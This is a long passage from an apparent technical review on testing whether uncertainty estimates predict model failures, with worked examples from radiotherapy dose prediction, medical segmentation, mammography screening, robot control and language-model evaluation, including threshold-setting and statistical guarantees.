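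Testing many combinations makes it more likely that one will show a strong correlation by chance. Schneider and colleagues tested three uncertainty methods, four ways of summarising each uncertainty map and three measures of error, and published all 36 correlations. Which method correlates best depends on the error measure. Mean uncertainty from a learned variance had the strongest correlation with mean absolute error (0.76, compared with 0.67 for the ensemble). But the ensemble had the stronger correlation with the share of points that match the reference dose within 1% and 1 mm (−0.52, compared with −0.35 for the learned variance). These correlations are negative because a higher share means a better prediction.

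If a researcher tried 20 summaries that were unrelated to the error and to each other on 40 cases, the best would have a correlation of about 0.30 on average, and there would be a 64% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. Summaries of the same uncertainty map resemble each other, so choosing the best one inflates the correlation less in practice. The remedy is to choose the summary on one set of patients and report its correlation on another.

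### Mixed groups

Suppose two hospitals contribute equally many cases, and uncertainty and error are unrelated within each. At the second hospital, average uncertainty and average error are both two within-hospital standard deviations higher. Each hospital's average then lies one standard deviation from the overall average, so the difference between hospitals adds a variance of 1 to the variance of 1 within them. That difference also produces all of the covariance, which is 1. Pooling the cases therefore gives a Pearson correlation of 1/2, and the Spearman correlation is 0.53.

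This uncertainty could direct attention to the second hospital, but staff at either one would do as well by picking scans at random. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, give a formula that separates the two signals. For large groups,

pooled ≈ between × √(ICC_u × ICC_e) + within × √[(1 − ICC_u)(1 − ICC_e)]

where the ICCs describe the likeness of uncertainties and of errors within a group. In the example both are 0.5, so the pooled correlation is the average of the other two, 1 and 0. With the same ICCs, a between-group correlation of 0.9 and a within-group correlation of −0.3 would give a pooled value of 0.3. The paper would report a positive result for an alarm that ranks every hospital's cases the wrong way round.

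When groups are large, the within-group value is easy to compute by ranking the uncertainties and the errors within each hospital, expressing the ranks as fractions, and correlating the two lists. Small groups make these ranks coarse, so Tu and colleagues fit a model that shares information between groups, available in their R package rankCorr. The between-group value is the correlation of the groups' medians. Its sample size is the number of groups, so with two hospitals it can only be 1 or −1 unless their medians tie. A paper should therefore report the pooled, within-group and between-group values, the number of groups, and whether every case or every group had equal weight, because one large hospital can dominate the result if every case counts equally.

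The failure AUROC is the share of failure-success pairs that a score ranks correctly, and these pairs can be split in the same way, into pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) does this for language models that answered each question several times. One confidence score ranked 58.3% of the pairs within a question correctly and 80.1% of the pairs from different questions. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that, for AI agents, a score based only on task difficulty can reach a pooled AUROC of 0.945 while staying at 0.5, or chance, within a task. A test with only one attempt per problem has no within-problem pairs, so even a very high AUROC could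 come from difficulty alone, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out.

Whether the pooled correlation or the correlation within one type of plan matters depends on the decision. In the dose study, prostate plans had the lowest error and significantly lower uncertainty than the rest, while head-and-neck plans had the highest error and, for two of the three methods, significantly higher uncertainty. Schneider and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign that the uncertainty reflects how hard a plan is to predict. A team that reviews plans of every kind needs the pooled correlation, though a rule to check all head-and-neck plans might give part of the benefit without any uncertainty estimate. A clinic that treats only prostate cancer needs the correlation among prostate plans.

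### When the population mix changes

An uncertainty estimate can beat another within every group and still lose when the groups are pooled. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs two scores, A and B, for groups in which half the cases are failures. Score A ranks every failure above every success from the same group, but it also ranks every case in one group above every case in the next. Score B is only moderately good at ranking failures above successes, both within groups and across them.

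| Test cases | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two groups, equal shares | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Three groups, equal shares | 0.67 | 0.71 |

With three groups, one third of the pairs come from the same group, and A ranks all of them correctly. It ranks only half of the remaining pairs correctly, so its total is 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67. Testing A on each group and on every mixture of two groups would miss the three-group mixture on which it loses.

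To look for such reversals in real data, Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 uncertainty methods, which form 595 pairs, on 11,019 published answers from one language model, Stable LM 2 12B, across four tasks. On the half of the answers kept for confirmation, one method won on all four tasks in 239 pairs, but in 66 of these the other method won on some mixture of the tasks.

Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its approximate rank within its own task, using the other half of the answers to set the scale, and all 66 reversals disappeared. This rank alignment needs no labels, so a hospital could apply it to a model in use. But it discards any information about which group has more failures. If one hospital's outlines fail 40% of the time and another's 2%, an aligned alarm would send about the same share of each hospital's outlines for review.

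Reversals were rarer for images. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared four confidence scores of one image classifier on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, at three levels of severity. When they sorted the damage into four families, the same score won in every family in 15 of 18 comparisons, and it always stayed ahead on every possible mixture. When they treated the 15 kinds of damage as separate groups, 14 comparisons had a consistent winner. The winner stayed ahead on every mixture in ten of these, three remained undecided, and one reversed by at least 0.05.

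A reversal of the correlation matters only if the mixture of groups that produces it could occur in use. The method also assumes that the cases within each group stay the same, so it doesn't cover a new scanner that changes one hospital's images.

### Shared causes

In segmentation, object size affects both uncertainty and error. Small objects tend to have lower Dice scores, as *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) confirms for brain lesions. Depending on how the pixel uncertainties are combined, either small or large objects can look more uncertain. On the lung scans in *ValUES* (2024), summed uncertainty grew with object size, and dividing the sum by object size removed this link.

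Guarino and colleagues note that cropping away background raises some summaries of uncertainty, such as the average above a chosen quantile, even though the uncertain regions stay the same. If one hospital crops its scans more tightly, its cases may look more uncertain for that reason alone.

A partial correlation estimates what is left after removing the effect of size. With r_ue for the correlation between uncertainty and error, and r_us and r_es for their correlations with size,

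partial r = (r_ue − r_us × r_es) / √[(1 − r_us²)(1 − r_es²)]

If uncertainty and error each have a correlation of −0.7 with size, and their correlation with each other is 0.5, the partial correlation controlling for size is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. The formula removes only linear effects of size, so comparing cases of similar size is a useful second check.

An alarm can still be useful when the partial correlation is near zero. Networks may outline small organs worse, and an alarm that flags small organs would then catch real failures. But a size threshold would catch the same failures without an ensemble. Hémon and colleagues therefore included predicted volume as a competing detector, ranking smaller structures as more likely to fail. If small organs score worse only because the same displacement lowers their Dice more, the correlation gives little information about which outlines are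 actually worse. Repeating the test with a surface distance in millimetres can help distinguish these explanations.

Image quality has a similar effect. In *ModelNet40-E*, Alonso, Li and Li (2025) added artificial laser-scanner noise to 3D shapes and tested seven classifiers. One of them, PointNet, fell from 89% accuracy on clean shapes to 34% under heavy noise. On an equal mixture of clean and heavily noisy shapes, a score that indicated only whether a shape was noisy would have a failure AUROC of 0.79 without using the classifier's output. *ModelNet40-E* avoids this problem by reporting AUROC separately for each noise level.

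### Biased correctness scores

For language models, the measured error can be wrong. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so researchers use a correctness function, a program that marks an answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such functions with four datasets, four models and eight uncertainty methods. Changing only the correctness function changed which uncertainty method ranked best.

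The main problem was answer length, which can affect both the uncertainty estimate and the correctness label. One common uncertainty estimate multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. If each has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens gets 0.59 and one of 20 tokens gets 0.12, so longer answers look more uncertain. A common correctness function, ROUGE-L F1, measures word overlap with a reference answer and penalises extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, which counts as wrong at the usual limit of 0.5. The longer answer is correct but gets both a high uncertainty and a failure label, so the uncertainty method appears to have detected a failure when there was none.

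#### How label errors change AUROC

Santilli and colleagues separate two situations. In the first, the correctness function makes mistakes that are unrelated to the uncertainty. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of those marked wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = ½ + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − ½)

If a and b are both 0.9, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Every method's value moves towards 0.5, but with enough data the methods stay in the same order as long as a + b is more than 1.

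The formula also shows why label errors distort the measured AUROC more when failures are rare. Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong and the correctness function mislabels a random 5% of all answers. Only half of the answers it marks as wrong are actually wrong, and a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.70.

In the second situation, the function's mistakes depend on the uncertainty. If the function tends to mark answers as correct when uncertainty is low and as wrong when it is high, the measured AUROC is too high. The opposite tendency makes it too low. The size of the distortion differs between uncertainty methods, so it can change their ranking, and a larger test set doesn't remove it.

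The experiments followed this pattern. Answer length alone was competitive as an uncertainty score when the correctness function compared words or measured similarity with an older language model, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. Four people also rated each of 450 answers, and the model judges agreed with them more closely than the other correctness functions did. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend model judges, but only after checking them against human ratings on the same task. If the same model both judges the answers and helps to compute the uncertainty, the judgements and the uncertainty scores may again share mistakes.

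#### Choosing the correctness function that makes a method win

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing a favourable correctness function. They counted how often each uncertainty method ranked in the top three on question-answering tests, first using the average over several model judges, then using the correctness function most favourable to that method.

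| Uncertainty method | Top three, average of judges | Top three, most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predicted answers | 0% | 19% |
| Perplexity, from the average token probability | 13% | 44% |
| Least probable token | 13% | 50% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Length finished in the top three in almost a third of the tests even when the judges' scores were averaged, which is hard to reconcile with its last place in the study by Santilli and colleagues. Either longer answers really were wrong more often in these tests or the judges are themselves biased by length, and only human ratings could show which.

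Their first remedy is to compute the AUROC separately for several judges, using different models and instructions, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the result can reach 0.04, which is as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halves it, and adding judges beyond about ten helps little. Averaging reduces random disagreement but not a bias that all the judges share.

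The second remedy is to remove the judge by using tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code with tests or text that must meet set constraints. But different uncertainty methods did well on different kinds of task, so a method that works on code may not work on open questions.

Movahhedrad and colleagues provide further evidence that the labels matter. In the first half of their answers, they found 62 pairs in which the winner on every task lost on some mixture. In the other half, 55 of these reversals persisted with the original labels, but only 13 persisted under all three ways of scoring the answers. For one task, the original labels counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

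#### Errors in the reference answers

No correctness function can correct for a wrong reference answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 questions in TriviaQA, a widely used quiz dataset, on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious faults in most of them. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the accepted answers include names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another asks what kodkods and caracals are types of, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at". A confident answer of "wild cats" may therefore be counted as a confident error.

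Disagreement between judges reveals only some of these faults, because the judges may all accept the same wrong reference. Checking only the confident failures biases the measured AUROC upwards, because every correction removes a case that the alarm missed. A fair check samples successes as well as failures, and the person doing it shouldn't see the uncertainty.

### A checklist for a paper that reports one correlation

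- Count the independent patients, videos or questions, and the failures. If the paper gives only the number of segments or images, assume the interval is wider than it looks.
- Check that the interval comes from resampling whole patients or other independent units. Don't accept a p-value in its place.
- Find out how many uncertainty estimates, summaries and error measures the researchers tried, and whether they chose the winner on separate cases.
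- Ask how high the correlation would be on the same cases if the uncertainty were perfect.
- Ask for the correlation within each hospital, scanner, task or type of case, and compare it with the pooled value. For an alarm at one hospital, use the within-hospital value.
- Compare the mix of groups in the test with the mix in use. If they differ, recompute the result with the expected shares.
- Test a trivial score, such as object size, noise level or answer length. The uncertainty estimate should beat it by more than chance would explain.
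- Repeat the analysis with an error measure that doesn't depend on the suspected shared cause.
- Have someone who can't see the uncertainty recheck a random sample of the labels, including cases marked as successes.

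## Setting an alarm threshold and counting what it catches

Even when the correlation passes all these checks, someone still has to choose the alarm threshold. That threshold determines how many failures the alarm misses and how many good cases staff check unnecessarily.

### The procedure

1. Define failure, using the error that matters for the decision and a limit chosen before anyone looks at the uncertainties.
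2. Choose a cap, either on the failure rate among accepted cases or on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of successes that the alarm flags.
3. Freeze the model, the uncertainty estimate and the way of summarising it into one number.
4. Divide the labelled cases into a threshold set and an evaluation set, with no patient in both.
5. Set the threshold on the first set. For a cap on failures, sort the cases by uncertainty and accept as many as possible while their failure rate stays within the cap. For a 5% cap on false alarms, take the value that 95% of the successes fall below.
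6. Apply the threshold unchanged to the evaluation set, and count the failures caught, the failures missed and the false alarms.

Step 5 picks the threshold that works best on the threshold set, so the failure rate on that set is likely to look slightly too good. If some patients are also in the evaluation set, the results there would share part of this bias.

Choosing the threshold to cap failures among accepted cases limits harm directly, but it requires labelled failures. Choosing it to cap false alarms requires only known successes, which are easier to collect, but does not limit missed failures.

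### A threshold for radiation doses

Schneider and colleagues followed this procedure in their dose study. Their networks calculate the dose from each beam segment much faster than the Monte Carlo simulation they replace, which tracks individual particles. They used 75 of the 130 patients for training, 10 for calibrating the uncertainty and 45 for testing.

A point passed if its predicted dose matched the simulated dose within a combined tolerance of 3 mm in position and 3% in dose. A segment failed if fewer than 95% of its points passed. The test patients were split into two halves with a similar mix of tumour sites. One half, plus the 10 calibration patients, provided 1,510 segments for setting the threshold, and the other provided 1,247 for evaluating it. For each uncertainty method, the threshold was set so that 10% of the accepted segments failed.

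The table shows the published rates as counts per 1,000 evaluation segments. The Spearman correlation is between mean uncertainty and mean absolute error on all test patients.

| Method | Spearman | Flagged | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Failure rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.64 | 550 | 105 | 32 | 445 | 7.2% |
| Learned variance | 0.76 | 400 | 88 | 45 | 312 | 7.5% |
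| Ensemble | 0.67 | 230 | 69 | 70 | 161 | 9.1% |

Learned variance had the highest correlation, but dropout caught the most failures and the ensemble raised the fewest false alarms. The total number of failures differs slightly between methods because each makes its own dose predictions. The paper's abstract gives 9.5% instead of 9.1% for the ensemble, which would add about three missed failures.

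All three methods met the 10% target, but it was an easy target because only about 14% of the segments would have failed without any alarm. The ensemble caught half the failures by flagging 23% of the segments, while flagging the same number at random would have caught 23% of the failures.

#### Why the correlation doesn't settle the choice

Learned variance's correlation of 0.76 is with the mean absolute error, but failure depends on the share of points that pass. The correlations with that share were much weaker and nearly equal, at −0.38 for dropout, −0.44 for learned variance and −0.41 for the ensemble. A team that chose learned variance because of the 0.76 would have based its choice on an error measure that the alarm doesn't use.

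Much of the difference between the methods also comes from how strict their thresholds happened to be. The failure rate among accepted segments rises slowly as more are accepted. For dropout, it was 7.2% with 45% accepted and would be about 14% with all of them. At that rate, misjudging the failure rate by one percentage point changes the acceptance rate by about eight points. Dropout's threshold was stricter than the evaluation patients required. Linear interpolation suggests that dropout could have accepted roughly 70% of segments and still met the target, compared with 77% for learned variance and 81% for the ensemble.

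The three methods probably ranked failures above successes about equally well. If uncertainty follows bell curves of equal width for failures and successes, the published rates correspond to failure AUROCs of about 0.69 for dropout, 0.71 for learned variance and 0.74 for the ensemble. With about 22 patients in the evaluation set, chance could easily account for these differences.

The best choice also depends on costs, which no correlation includes. Suppose that checking a flagged segment costs 1 unit and always repairs a failure, while a missed failure costs H units. At the published thresholds, the total cost per 1,000 segments is 550 + 32H for dropout, 400 + 45H for learned variance and 230 + 70H for the ensemble. The cheapest policy is then:

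- no alarm at all, if H is below about 3
- the ensemble, if H is between 3 and 7
- learned variance, if H is between 7 and 12
- dropout, if H is between 12 and 14
- checking every segment, if H is above 14.

Each method could use a different threshold, so this compares three particular alarms, not the methods in general. But it shows how narrow the useful range can be. If missing a failure is 20 times as bad as making a check, none of these alarms is worth using.

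A patient receives a whole plan, and the plans averaged about 52 segments. At the ensemble's threshold, an average plan would contain three or four undetected failures. Their dose errors may partly cancel when the segments are added up, so only a test on complete plans could show how often the total dose is wrong.

### Rare failures and false alarms

About 30% of the ensemble's alarms were real. That share depends heavily on how common failures are. If p is the failure rate, s the share of failures that the alarm catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

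share of alarms that are real = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Take an alarm that catches 90% of failures and flags 10% of successes, which is much better than any of the three above. Among 10,000 cases, it gives these counts:

| Failure rate | Failures | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

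The AUROC is the same in every row. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.09% for half the alarms to be real at a failure rate of 0.1%. Improving the model can therefore make a larger share of its alarms false, because good cases still trigger them while there are fewer failures to catch.

A precision-recall curve reflects this problem. Precision is the share of alarms that flag real failures, and recall is the share of failures caught. The area under the curve, PR-AUC, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. It equals the failure rate for a random ranking.

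*Uncertainty-Aware Mapping from 3D Keypoints to Anatomical Landmarks for Markerless Biomechanics* (Pace, De Nunzio and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes the positions of 20 points on a moving body and predicts 43 anatomical landmarks, from which other software can calculate joint movements. Motion-capture recordings served as the labels, and 50 dropout passes provided the uncertainty estimates. Across video frames, the uncertainty had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the average landmark error. For detecting frames with an error above 50 mm, it had an AUROC of 0.92 but a PR-AUC of only 0.39.

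Pace and colleagues don't report how many frames had errors above 50 mm. If uncertainty again follows two bell curves of equal width, the two areas together imply a failure rate of about 2%. In one minute of recording at 60 frames per second, about 80 of the 3,600 frames would then have errors that large. A threshold that caught three quarters of them would also flag more than 300 good frames. That may be acceptable if software drops the flagged frames, but it would be tedious if a person had to inspect them.

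The same study gives a reason to check whether adding an uncertainty output makes a model less accurate. Keeping only the most confident 10% of frames lowered the mean error from 25.5 mm to 16.8 mm, a reduction of 34%. But a simpler version of the network, without the learned variance output, had a mean error of 21.1 mm on all frames, so the error on the selected 10% was only about 20% lower than the simpler version's. The learned variance also added little to the uncertainty from dropout.

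#### Many checks in one run

A monitor that checks a robot many times during a task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, about 63% of successful runs with 100 checks will trigger at least one alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) found that a classifier can rank steps well by failure risk and still give frequent warnings. They trained it on the internal activations of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. When part of the image was hidden, the classifier detected the steps just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972 and a PR-AUC of 0.352. On runs with normal images, it gave an average of 3.3 warnings per run. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs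 with normal images.

Requiring two alarms to agree can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines an alarm for unfamiliar observations with one for uncertain actions. Stopping the robot when either alarm went off caught every failure but often interrupted successful runs. Stopping it only when both went off caught 91% of failures with far fewer false alarms. If each alarm has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, stopping only when both go off keeps the combined rate at or below 5%, whereas stopping when either goes off could raise it to 10%.

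### Guarantees on accepted cases

Meeting a 10% target on one evaluation set doesn't prove that the true failure rate is below 10%, because the sample may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a threshold with a statistical bound on that rate. Suppose the threshold accepts n labelled cases and k of them are failures. The upper bound b is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with a probability of only δ:

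Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j = 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. If there are no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. With δ = 0.05, certifying a failure rate of at most 5% takes 59 labeled accepted cases without a failure, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995.

Each threshold tried is another chance for the error bound to fail, so the method has to correct for the number tried. Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a threshold in the middle of the confidence ranking. If the bound is below the target error rate, they next try accepting more cases, and otherwise fewer. With 5,000 labelled cases the search takes 13 steps, so each step is allowed a failure probability of δ/13 instead of δ.

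They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. For a 1% target and δ = 0.001, the chosen threshold accepted 79% of the separate test images, of which 0.92% were wrong. The paper reports an upper bound of 0.99%, but its own formula gives about 1.5%. I calculated this from the roughly 3,911 of 5,000 labelled images that the algorithm accepted, which included about 31 errors, with δ divided among 13 steps. The published example therefore understates how many images must be rejected to guarantee the 1% target at 99.9% confidence.

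*ShiftGuard* shows more realistically what certification requires. It fixes all its candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels and divides an overall δ of 0.05 among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. As a result, certifying a 5% failure rate takes at least 171 accepted cases without a failure. With 1,000 labelled images, entropy met the 5% target and accepted 85% of the test images, of which 2.05% were wrong. This error rate was below 5% mostly because certification requires a safety margin. With only 250 labelled images, the procedure could not certify any threshold for either of the two scores that used distance from the training features, so it accepted no images with those scores.

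*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which applies such thresholds to decisions by language models, tests candidates in order from the strictest to the most permissive and stops at the first one that fails. An unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test by chance, so each test can use the full δ instead of a share of it.

These guarantees assume that the labelled cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same population. They also apply only to the exact system tested. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), the system includes every stage from generating an answer to searching for a formal proof, so replacing any stage requires a new calibration.

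The ensemble in the dose study would not pass such a test. Its threshold accepted about 960 evaluation segments, of which about 87 failed. Even if the segments were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 11%, above the 10% target. Segments from the same patient are alike, so the true bound is higher.

A rise in the overall failure rate can also push the failure rate among accepted segments above the target, even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose the ensemble's alarm still caught 49% of failures and passed 82% of successes at a hospital where 30% of segments failed. The failure rate among accepted segments would then be 21%, more than twice the target.

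### Guarantees on false alarms

Robot researchers often have many recordings of successful runs and few of failures, so they cap the false-alarm rate instead. The usual tool is conformal prediction, a family of methods that sets thresholds by ranking new cases among old ones. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use it with a robot-control model. Their uncertainty estimate is the disagreement between the model and slightly altered copies of it. They set the threshold as follows:

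1. Record n successful runs under normal conditions.
2. For each run, take the highest uncertainty reached at any moment.
3. Sort these maxima and use number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom as the threshold, where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 50 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 49th-lowest value. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51 runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. A 5% cap requires at least 19 runs. Taking one maximum per run also accounts for repeated checks, because the cap applies to the whole run.

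The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty is unrelated to error. A random number would satisfy it too, but would flag only about 5% of failures. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false, which depends on the failure rate.

The derivation requires that the new run be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary reasons this fails in practice, including worn hardware, drifting sensors, changed surroundings and different operators. Using one value per run removes the dependence between moments within a run, but it does not correct for gradual changes from week to week.

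Lee and Har state that their guarantee covers only successful runs under the original conditions, so they also tested the old thresholds in 6,000 simulated runs under 12 kinds of changed conditions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, and chance gives 0.5. It averaged 0.76 but was only 0.61 in one set of tasks with moved objects.

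Alarms can fail more obviously on physical robots. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested several scores on robots that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They set the thresholds on successful runs under familiar conditions, then started some runs with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar object nearby, or with a towel of a new colour. Most scores performed worse on these runs, and some alarms flagged nearly every run, including almost all the successful ones.

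Xu and colleagues observed that successful runs under the new conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggested that perhaps these should count as failures. Relabelling them after seeing the alarms would defeat the purpose of defining failure first. They also set a separate threshold for each new setting, using successful runs from that setting. This helped, but it requires collecting labelled runs in every new setting.

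Calibration can also include artificially altered conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions, both when training a failure detector and when setting its threshold. For one policy on a physical robot, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.41 to 0.54. However, an alarm that flagged every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed, so F1 is a poor basis for deciding whether the detector is useful.

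### What happens after an alarm

The best threshold depends on how much time and effort it takes to respond to a flagged case and how many failures the response fixes. The simplest response is to replace the prediction with a slow but exact calculation. Schneider and colleagues propose sending flagged segments to a Monte Carlo simulation, or recalculating the whole plan if too many of its segments are flagged. A false alarm then only adds calculation time.

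That time includes the cost of computing the uncertainty. The ensemble takes about six times as long as a single network and dropout about ten times, while learned variance adds almost nothing. If a simulation takes 60 times as long as one network pass, the average time per segment, in network passes, is

- 6 + 0.23 × 60 = 20 for the ensemble
- 1 + 0.40 × 60 = 25 for learned variance
- 10 + 0.55 × 60 = 43 for dropout.

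Simulating everything would take 60. The ensemble is faster than learned variance only if a simulation takes longer than about 29 network passes. At these thresholds, the ensemble also misses more failures.

*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes a similar trade-off for computer-controlled machines. An exact program can check whether a machine is about to violate a safety requirement, but it is often too slow to run during operation. A neural network gives a fast approximate answer, and its uncertainty is used to identify answers that the system should reject. If the system rejects an answer and there is no time to run the exact check, the machine needs another safe response, such as switching to a simpler controller.

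#### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Human review is slower and doesn't correct every failure. If an alarm catches 69 failures and reviewers overlook one in five of them, they correct only about 55.

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a clinical test of this arrangement. Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past screening exams from 15,522 women in Utrecht. An AI model estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the model was certain, its answer alone determined whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam, as in normal screening. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

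The model was certain about 38% of the exams, so radiologists had to read only 62%. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 for normal double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The model separated cancers from normal exams much better when it was certain (AUROC 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87). One cancer that radiologists had found would have gone undetected because the model was confidently wrong.

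These results are strong evidence that uncertainty can be used to divide work between a model and people, but the study used old exams. Women whom only the AI would have recalled never had the extra tests, so some early cancers may have been counted as false alarms. Radiologists might also read differently if they saw only the difficult exams. Verboom called for further research, ideally a prospective trial. Another drawback, which the detection rates don't measure, is that 19% of the recalled women would be recalled without any radiologist looking at their exam, and most women prefer that at least one does.

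Some models' uncertainty isn't good enough to set an alarm on. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* reports that the dropout uncertainties of right and wrong answers overlapped almost completely, so it advises against using them to decide which tissue images a pathologist should see.

#### Giving no answer

Having the model abstain is the easiest response to build, but it leaves those cases undecided. *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts* shows the usual trade-off. Accuracy approached 100% when the model answered only its most confident cases, but it then answered a substantially smaller share of them all. High-risk lesions also had higher uncertainty, so a model that abstains may be least likely to answer for the patients who most need a decision.

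A robot that stops while holding a heavy object, or halfway through a movement near a person, may be more likely to cause harm than one that finishes the task badly. Mahato and Ren point out that aborting neither diagnoses the problem nor recovers the task, and that a real safety system would need a tested fallback policy. An evaluation of such a system's false alarms should therefore include the harm done by unnecessary stops.

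## Evidence from image models on familiar and new data

The easiest way to test an uncertainty estimate is on images held back from the collection that supplied the training data. But a correlation between uncertainty and error measured this way may not hold at another hospital, on another scanner or under other imaging conditions, where staff would need the alarm.

### High correlations from very few scans

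*Multi-Modal Segmentation of 3D Brain Scans Using Neural Networks* (Zopes, Platscher and colleagues, 2021) describes a pipeline that outlines 27 brain structures on CT and three types of MRI. It makes 15 dropout passes per scan and measures how much each structure's volume varies between passes, relative to its mean volume. It then averages this variation over all structures to get the scan's uncertainty. Across the four scan types, the Pearson correlation between uncertainty and the average Dice score ranged from −0.85 to −0.98. The correlation is negative because a higher Dice score means a better outline. Based on these results, the pipeline warns the user when the uncertainty exceeds 1.0% on one type of MRI or 2.5% on the other scans.

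Each correlation comes from only five or six test scans. For a correlation of −0.85 on six scans, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.98 to −0.12. One bad scan can also produce a correlation this strong almost by itself. Suppose uncertainty and Dice have Pearson and Spearman correlations of zero across five scans, and a sixth scan has uncertainty six standard deviations above their mean and Dice six below. Across all six scans, the Pearson correlation is then −0.86, but the Spearman correlation is only −0.43. Zopes and colleagues give no rank correlations and no values without the worst scan, so a single scan could account for most of the correlation they report.

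The correlations could still be real. Averaging over 27 structures reduces chance errors, which raises the highest correlation possible. But everyone in the two databases was healthy, whereas the warning is also meant to catch corrupted scans and unrecognised disease. The paper does not report how many bad outlines the two limits catch or miss. Zopes and colleagues call poor generalisation to other scanners and settings the biggest obstacle to using such networks widely.

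Larger tests on familiar data give more moderate results. In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026) retrained four models that predict the outcome of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer from scans and patient data. All the patients came from one hospital, and the test groups had 241 patients for side effects and 85 for tumour control and survival. When the researchers removed the half of patients with the most uncertain predictions, the accuracy of the model for swallowing problems rose from about 80% to over 90%, with both dropout and an ensemble. Only 22% of patients had these problems, so always predicting "no problem" would be right 78% of the time. Part of the gain may come from keeping mostly low-risk patients, for whom that answer is nearly always right.

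The choice of uncertainty estimate mattered even within this one hospital. Test-time augmentation gave mixed results for the side-effect models. The researchers suggest that random changes suited to a CT image may be unrealistic for a map of radiation doses.

### Plain softmax confidence against elaborate scores

*ShiftGuard* compares ways of detecting the 708 errors that one classifier made on 10,000 familiar CIFAR-10 photographs. Despite its name, it includes no test on shifted data. Softmax confidence had a failure AUROC of 0.923, and distance from the training features had 0.822. Combining softmax confidence, entropy and distance gave 0.881, so adding distance made the detector worse.

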